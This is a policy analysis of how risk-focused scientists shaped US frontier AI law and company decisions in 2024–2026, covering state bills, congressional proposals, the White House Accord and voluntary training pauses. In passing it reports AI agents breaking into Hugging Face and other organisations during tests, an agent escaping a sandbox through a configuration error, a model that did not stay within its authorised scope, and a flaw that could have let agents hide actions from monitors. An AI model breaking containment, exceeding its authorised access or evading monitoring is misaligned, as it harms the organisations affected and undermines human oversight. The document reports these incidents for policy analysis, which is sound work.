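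Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think that states may move faster than Congress. Their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that after the November elections Democrats held 30 governorships and had gained full control of six more states. However, many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, which would not require anyone to test a frontier model.

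### Did the scientists lose in 2024?

By the scientists' own standard, which treated SB 1047 as the bare minimum, every later law falls short. The provisions they lost matter most to their argument, because they fear a model that nobody can safely release, and a company that only has to publish a risk assessment can still release it. Their power over the release ban (Dahl's M) was close to zero in both states once the bill reached the governor, even if it had been high in the legislature.

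The case that the scientists influenced later laws is also fairly strong. *Managing extreme AI risks* proposed incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits in 2023, and each is now binding in at least one state. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener said the debate had forced the major laboratories "to get specific" about the protections they could offer. He then wrote SB 53, and lawmakers in two other states worked from similar text. Without the campaign for SB 1047, Newsom would have had no reason to convene the expert group when he did. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, traces that law's outside evaluations to the same group.

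But the companies had already accepted much of what survived. Wiener presented SB 1047 as a way of turning their voluntary commitments into law. Legislators might have passed a disclosure law even without the scientists, once ChatGPT had made AI a political issue and companies had published safety frameworks to copy. The scientists probably made such laws more likely and brought them about sooner, and directed them towards catastrophic risk when Newsom and others could have settled for rules on deepfakes and privacy. Their support was not enough to enact shutdown duties and release bans, where companies had more to lose.

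Dated drafts from Hochul's office would help show what each side gave up and at whose request. A comparison with states where scientists did not campaign would also help. If legislators there copy SB 53 as readily as those in Illinois did, the scientists' main contribution was probably getting the first text written. The strictest surviving rule is also untested, since Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. An auditor who finds that a company has broken its own promises can report the breach but cannot withdraw the model.

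## Congress and the president in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, no federal statute required an AI developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks or to report a dangerous failure, and none did in early December 2026. In between, AI agents broke into a company, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, and voters gave Democrats control of both houses. Federal policy changed in 2026 mainly because the president's officials began to influence who could use new models, without a new law from Congress.

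### The law at the end of 2025

Federal policy had been moving away from restraints on AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023. That year, President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, and his administration cancelled the requirement to share results, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

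This left most regulation to the states, and Republicans in Washington tried to override state rules, which lawyers call preemption. In mid-2025 the Senate Commerce Committee worked on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation for a budget bill. Senate rules keep provisions with little bearing on the budget out of such bills, so the committee tied the moratorium to federal funding. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, states would have had to comply to get money from a federal broadband programme. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI rules, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Illinois enacted its audit law seven months later.

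Some senators wanted much stricter federal law. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a bill in 2025 requiring developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this requirement with the existing mix of voluntary commitments and agency guidance. The bill turned a demand of risk-focused scientists into a federal proposal, step 3 on the five-step scale, and was still at that step a year later.

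### Approval without a statute

The administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and warned that it was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. But the investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

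O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Trump signed an order in June letting the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agreed. That month Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them because a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that officials had asked the company to stagger the release and let them approve each customer's access. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary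 and said it should not become the long-term default.

Sources disagree about whether the administration "approves" releases. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that it was dictating which companies could have the latest models, but a White House official said that it gives no approvals for private companies' releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The official may be right about the law, since no statute requires a company to ask. But in June both leading companies had models that only customers on a government-approved list could use, which is government approval in practice. It is less clear that every later model went through the same process. In August the government introduced a voluntary security review with unclear terms, but in December Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026)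 still described approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach.

Hawley said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that he was glad the administration was testing models informally but wanted "a little more process around it". The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the executive can impose severe sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute, preset thresholds or published reasons. A future president could use the same freedom against a company whose chatbot he considers too "woke". Some companies seem to have had similar worries. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by the end of June, people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation.

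The administration's control has some of the effect of the licences that Bengio and Hinton had asked for, but it rests on officials' discretion rather than a published rule. On the five-step scale, officials have halted releases (step 5) without a general binding rule (step 4). Neither scientists nor the company developing a model can find out in advance which test results would stop its release.

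This came about because Anthropic issued a warning about its own product. The warning concerned hackers rather than a model escaping human control. Anthropic seems to have had considerable influence in Dahl's sense, since it is hard to imagine officials acting so fast if the company had kept quiet, though it cannot have wanted them to start with its own models.

### From the break-in to the recess

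On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The most important federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed two days later, but the incident did not lead to it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in early June. They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four more members from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The text in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a time stamp from the morning of 22 July, so the drafters must have done nearly all the work before they knew of the break-in.

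The bill was still written with such events in mind. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by evading the control of its developer or user, for example. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* lists independent audits and transparency reports among developers' duties. The secretary of commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

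Many safety advocates nevertheless opposed the June draft because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to loss of control but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but still judged it worse than nothing as written because of the override. California law already provided for incident reports and whistleblower protection, and a weak federal law could have removed more safeguards than it added.

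Eleven AI bills had passed House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, members returned to Washington on the 14th to a much more anxious debate. The House had four legislative days left before the campaign (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI for all senators.

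Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which the country already had. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could police themselves. Among Republican senators, John Barrasso saw no solution that would get a vote in the time available, while Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass a narrow bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their models. He would seek unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Kennedy was right to think that any larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

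Safety groups set out their demands during the same days. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group whose president is Brad Carson, published a letter dated 16 September. Its signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, along with Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. ARI (2026) lists three main demands: that government rather than companies set binding standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that states stay free to go further than Congress. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) used the break-in to argue for a more specific rule requiring companies to report incidents during internal training and testing and to preserve the logs.

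On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A week later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who runs the AI Futures Project, testified to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He complained that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had spent just six days there. He also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research and development from around half to roughly 10%.

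That last request was unusually concrete for one from scientists, because an outsider could measure compliance. It also went much further than most of the bills then before Congress, and no Republican who could schedule a vote had endorsed anything like it.

### The White House Accord

The president obtained a pledge instead of a law. On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, or their deputies, signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to keep their tools from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally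 binding". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told AP that it was "no substitute for hard law".

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and the head of the government's personnel office, none of whom is an AI scientist. According to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure, and AI companies. Scientists are not listed as a separate group, though they could reach the force through a nonprofit or an employer.

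Clayton had already rejected a pause, because other countries would carry on. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* also reports that he thinks existing product liability and consumer protection laws can deal with AI harms. Those laws may make companies careful, but they mostly apply after someone is harmed, and a company that causes a large enough catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage.

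The task force became somewhat stricter. On 9 October it said that developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. But on 17 October it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It was doing so partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Clayton said his officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations fix their systems, but he named no law that would have required Anthropic to obey.

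On 3 December the administration met the signatories and agreed deadlines. According to the White House, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have a committee of its board review compliance.

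Outside audits were one of the scientists' main demands in 2023, so the deadline is a partial success for them. It also comes much sooner than the one in Illinois, where the first mandatory audits are due in 2028. But the companies choose and hire their auditors, and nothing released by early October gave the force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

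The pledge may be less voluntary than it looks. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, the defence official on the force, has said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Such a threat is power by Bachrach and Baratz's test, but it belongs to the president, who can use it for purposes other than safety or drop it when he likes. If an auditor reports next spring that a model is dangerous, neither the auditor nor the public can force anyone to act.

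### What the election changed

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. As of 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the margin at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That count omits three House seats and may not yet be certified in every state. The Senate figure includes independents who sit with the Democrats.

The House can pass a bill by majority vote. In the Senate, a minority can block a vote on a bill by prolonging debate, called a filibuster, unless 60 senators vote to end the debate. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override the veto.

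| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |

These figures assume that every member attends and every Democrat votes in favour. If six Democratic senators sided with the companies, an override would need 17 Republicans, or 39% of them. If the Democrats took all three missing House seats, they would need 28 Republicans there instead of 31.

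Four Republican senators do not seem hard to find. Hawley and Kennedy have written safety bills, and Wiblin also names Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as a leader of the push for action. Finding eleven who will defy Trump on a strict bill is much harder. Wiblin thinks this would require either another incident at least as shocking as the break-in or rules too weak to do much. He sees more hope in measures that both parties already like, such as whistleblower protections, and in attaching AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto.

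Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This does not establish a mandate for AI safety, because the question put AI and data centres together, and a person angry about electricity prices would have answered yes. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Wiblin's ranking of AI as the fourth or fifth cause of the backlash is compatible with the poll, since voters can have several major reasons.

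On 9 November the outgoing, Republican-led Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections for electricity customers near data centres. That was six votes more than overriding a veto requires. The result hinted that concern about those customers can win votes in Congress, but no frontier safety bill had faced a comparable vote.

### The bills of late 2026

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act after the election, and new bills arrived in early December. The three most ambitious would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three would override stronger state laws, although Republicans had made such an override a condition of their support six months earlier.

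| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Introduced in July, since revised | Commerce Department | Overrides only weaker ones |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Commerce Department | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate | Commerce Department, since release needs prior approval | Keeps stronger ones |
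| Anthropic's draft | Private draft shared with members of Congress | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced in both houses in September | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development until an agency exists | Not a central issue |

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approvals into a licensing system. It comes closer than any other federal bill to what Bengio and Hinton proposed in 2023, except Sanders's ban, which goes further. The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes less, but Lau and colleagues report that it adds duties to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had described this danger in September.

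Anthropic's draft would be much harder for a regulator to use. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only if it posed a near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from the arbitrary treatment that the Cato Institute complains about, but it could also delay or block action when hours might matter.

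None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the core ideas, and members had not settled whether federal law should override state law. House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

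The revisions also make votes harder to win. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she may proceed without him. Her bill would then require more of companies and leave states freer, as safety groups wanted, but it would lose the support of the Republican who wrote the first version. Losing him may not matter for getting past a filibuster, but it does for overriding a veto.

### The argument from competition with China

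Johnson, Clayton and Trump all give the same main reason for refusing to restrain American AI companies. Set out in full, it has three premises:

1. Restraint would cost the United States its lead over China in AI.
2. The country that leads in AI will decide the terms of everyone's security.
3. The two countries cannot verify an agreement to restrain themselves together.

If all three are true, restraint makes Americans less safe whether China restrains itself or not.

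Whether the first premise holds depends on how strict the restraint is. Suppose, for illustration, that America leads by nine months and every new model must undergo a 30-day review. If developers keep working during the review, each release comes a month late but the delays don't add up, so the lead falls to eight months and stays there. A six-month halt to training would cut the lead from nine months to three, while requiring incident reports would barely shorten it. Some rules might even protect the lead. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the contents of American models. If so, a requirement to secure them would slow China down.

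Opponents of regulation can reply that a month may soon matter much more. If AI takes over AI research and progress becomes ten times faster, a month's delay would lose as much progress as a ten-month delay does today. This argument is serious, but it relies on the same acceleration that risk-focused scientists regard as dangerous. The administration has also not always acted as if every month mattered. It held back American models in June, and in December 2025 it had agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had been shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments.

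The scientists answer the second premise by arguing that a lead is worth little if the leader cannot control what it has built. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and a larger American lead would not have stopped them. Kokotajlo told the senators that companies that had automated their research would have to rely on AI-generated explanations to know what their own systems were doing.

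Supporters of the race reply that an uncontrolled Chinese system would be just as dangerous, and that a controlled one could be used against the United States, so they would rather have the more careful country in front. This preference is reasonable, but it supports restraint once that country has a lead, because a country can be more careful only by giving up some of its lead. A government that thinks China's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe will never give up any, like the team in the Intelligence Rising calculation that values its rival's success at zero.

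The third premise is the strongest, at least for a treaty that limits what models can do, because it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is computing. Even tracking the chips is difficult, including those that American companies design and American law controls. American officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had smuggled restricted chips to China, and the Commerce Department did not put it on a trade blacklist until November 2026.

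But cooperation doesn't always need inspectors. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A government can warn its rival that an AI agent has escaped without either side verifying anything, because both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games faced that confusion. Talks also help governments find out which limits they could check. A sceptic can fairly object that talks commit China to nothing, and that it may take part mainly to slow the Americans down.

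The argument is a serious objection to a long American pause that China does not match, but a very weak one to incident reports, audits or stronger security, which would cause delays of days or weeks at most. Johnson was talking about "a moratorium", but he was explaining why companies should regulate themselves, and most of the bills before Congress do not include a moratorium.

### How far it was a policy window

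In September 2026 two of Kingdon's three conditions for a policy window were in place. The break-in and Coxon's resignation had made loss of control a problem that leaders of both parties had to talk about, and proposals were ready, since FRONTIER had been public for weeks. The third condition, political will, was missing among the few people who mattered most. The president opposed legislation, the Speaker agreed with him, and the House was about to go into recess. The election then put people who want a law in charge of the chamber, but they lack the votes to override a veto.

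By December, the window in Congress was therefore partly open for incident reporting and audits, which had support in both parties and which the administration had begun to ask for. It was open for licensing only if Trump wanted a legal basis for what his officials were already doing. There was no sign of a window for a ban or a long pause. The White House had its own, quicker window in the spring. Once officials saw Mythos as a cyber threat, they could use powers they already had and didn't need Congress to pass a bill. That fits Burja and Lerangis's view of who reliably affects decisions.

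Scientists contributed to each of the three conditions, but very unequally. They did much to define the problem. They had described loss of control for years, and researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in and published their findings, so Congress did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. Carson notes that they could do so only within the limits OpenAI set.

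The scientists' part in the proposals is also easy to find, since the main powers in the December bills were already in *Managing extreme AI risks*. The late drafts also meet all three demands in the safety groups' September letter, including the one about state law, which the June draft had not met. The groups' opposition is a plausible reason for that change, though the election had also removed the need to please Republican leaders. Some of the wording came through the states, as Anthropic's draft borrows from California's recent laws. Scott Wiener will sit in the new House.

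Scientists contributed much less to the political will. The voters who punished the majority party had many other complaints, and a scandal over the private life of Nvidia's chief executive probably helped chip controls more that autumn than any testimony about extinction. Scientists did not change the president's public position, though they may have influenced his officials' thinking.

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027, a month after the new Congress meets. Clayton has said the force will consider what Congress could do. If he recommends mandatory incident reports and Trump agrees, Democrats will need four Republican senators instead of eleven for that measure.

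## When people worried about AI run the companies

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman can stop a training run at their own companies without waiting for Congress to act, and both have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If warnings fail only because the people who believe them lack authority, as Burja and Lerangis's argument suggests, their companies should show much more restraint than governments have.

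The test is imperfect because someone who thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone would be unlikely to found a company to build it. The people in charge are therefore those whose worries didn't rule out building it. Amodei also doesn't want the pause that the signatories of the 2023 letter called for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. When he declines to pause, he may be doing what he thinks best rather than giving way to pressure.

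### Who can stop a model

A chief executive can halt a training run by telling the engineers to stop, but the board can dismiss the chief executive, so it formally has final authority. Some AI companies have added further checks. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and a safety committee can hold back a release that management wants. Anthropic's founders created a trust whose members own no shares in the company but can elect most of its directors. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so no board could resist him for long.

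Investors pay for the computing power, though they don't vote on individual training runs. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest stock market debut in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Staff have no formal say either, but they can refuse to do the work, and a company can't easily replace hundreds of experienced AI researchers at once.

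### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he was not "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. Four of the six directors made the decision: the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. As directors of a nonprofit, they owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

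Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so they stood to lose money. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

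The people involved still disagree about why OpenAI's board fired Altman. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified that he had written a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. But Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for the last days of the dispute, denied that the board had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in that conclusion, though Shear's account supports it. If Toner is right, the dispute did involve safety, because the directors lacked the information they needed to oversee it.

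The episode suggests that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control when the staff can move together to a company with plenty of computing power. Even directors willing to see OpenAI collapse could not have stopped its work, because the same people would have continued it at Microsoft. The employees' threat to leave counted as power by Bachrach and Baratz's test, and they used it to get Altman back. The directors had made their task harder by giving the staff almost no explanation. Nobody on the board was trying to halt a training run, so the episode doesn't show whether a board could. A board that could point to a particular dangerous model might keep more of its employees.

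### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A company can also try to bind itself in advance, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause if a model's capabilities outran the company's safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

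The reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is coherent, but the resulting commitment requires little of Anthropic. Amodei himself believes that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead that would oblige it to pause. A voluntary pledge also matters most when keeping it would hurt the company, which is when the company has most reason to rewrite it.

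### Amodei's three steps

Seven months later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

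He also explained why he had not favoured a pause in 2023. The models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so in his opinion researchers would have learned little about the dangers of later ones. The current models are worth studying, and he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
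2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first of the three steps. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and said publicly that pacing had been a main topic there for weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This is a large qualification because a model kept for internal use can still help build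 the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal tests. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but that Trump refused a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. So the executives mostly agreed on a direction, but the governments whose help they needed for the second and third steps did not.

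Both companies have since let evaluators in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but thinks that neither gives evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Even with full access, an evaluator from METR could only report what it had seen, and a rival or a legislator would have to act on the report. Amodei compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks, but those regulators can impose penalties.

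In his 30 November sequel, Amodei asked for that kind of backing. He wants a federal law that would let regulators block dangerous training runs, releases or internal uses, because one company that ignores voluntary standards could endanger everyone (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Romero mentions a more cynical reading of the first essay, as publicity before Anthropic sold shares. Publicity may have been one motive for the essays, but it is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision, eleven days after the sale, to announce a delay to its next product.

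### What the companies stopped in 2026

In every case below the company decided for itself, without a court order, a new law or a rival's promise to do likewise.

| Company and month | What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
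| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Followed its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Shelved |
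| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Detection of misuse was not good enough | Until it improves |

OpenAI also moved resources to safety during the August pause, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The September pause was wider but shorter. An agent had used a configuration error to escape an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but didn't announce this until 23 October. Anyone relying on its public statements would probably have thought for three weeks that the pause was still on.

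OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own containment. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed them and now trains its frontier models without internet access. Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this as of 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026). Outsiders therefore had to take much of OpenAI's account on trust when training restarted.

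Anthropic's delay in November is the most interesting case because no accident forced it. Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January and may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by then. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when the model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic reassigned dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. UA.News reports that smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

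Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this almost worthless, like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. The waits would then add 84 days in total. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add 360 to 540. These totals are probably too high, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei calls his 14 days a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports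 that the wait could grow over time.

### Why each company might wait for the other

Two companies can both want to slow down and still not do it. In the invented example below, each company's market position is worth 10 points if both restrain themselves or both race. If only one races, its position rises to 14 and the other's falls to 4. Each company that races also creates a risk of catastrophe, which lowers both companies' expected totals by 3 points. The first number in each cell is company A's total and the second is company B's.

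| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 1, 11 |
| **A races** | 11, 1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A gets more points by racing (11 instead of 10 if B doesn't race, 4 instead of 1 if B does), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 4 points each, although both would prefer the 10 each they would get if neither raced.

The result depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. Let h be the harm that one company's racing does to each company, which was 3 above. If B restrains itself, A gets 14 − h by racing and 10 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 10 − 2h by racing and 4 − h by restraining itself.

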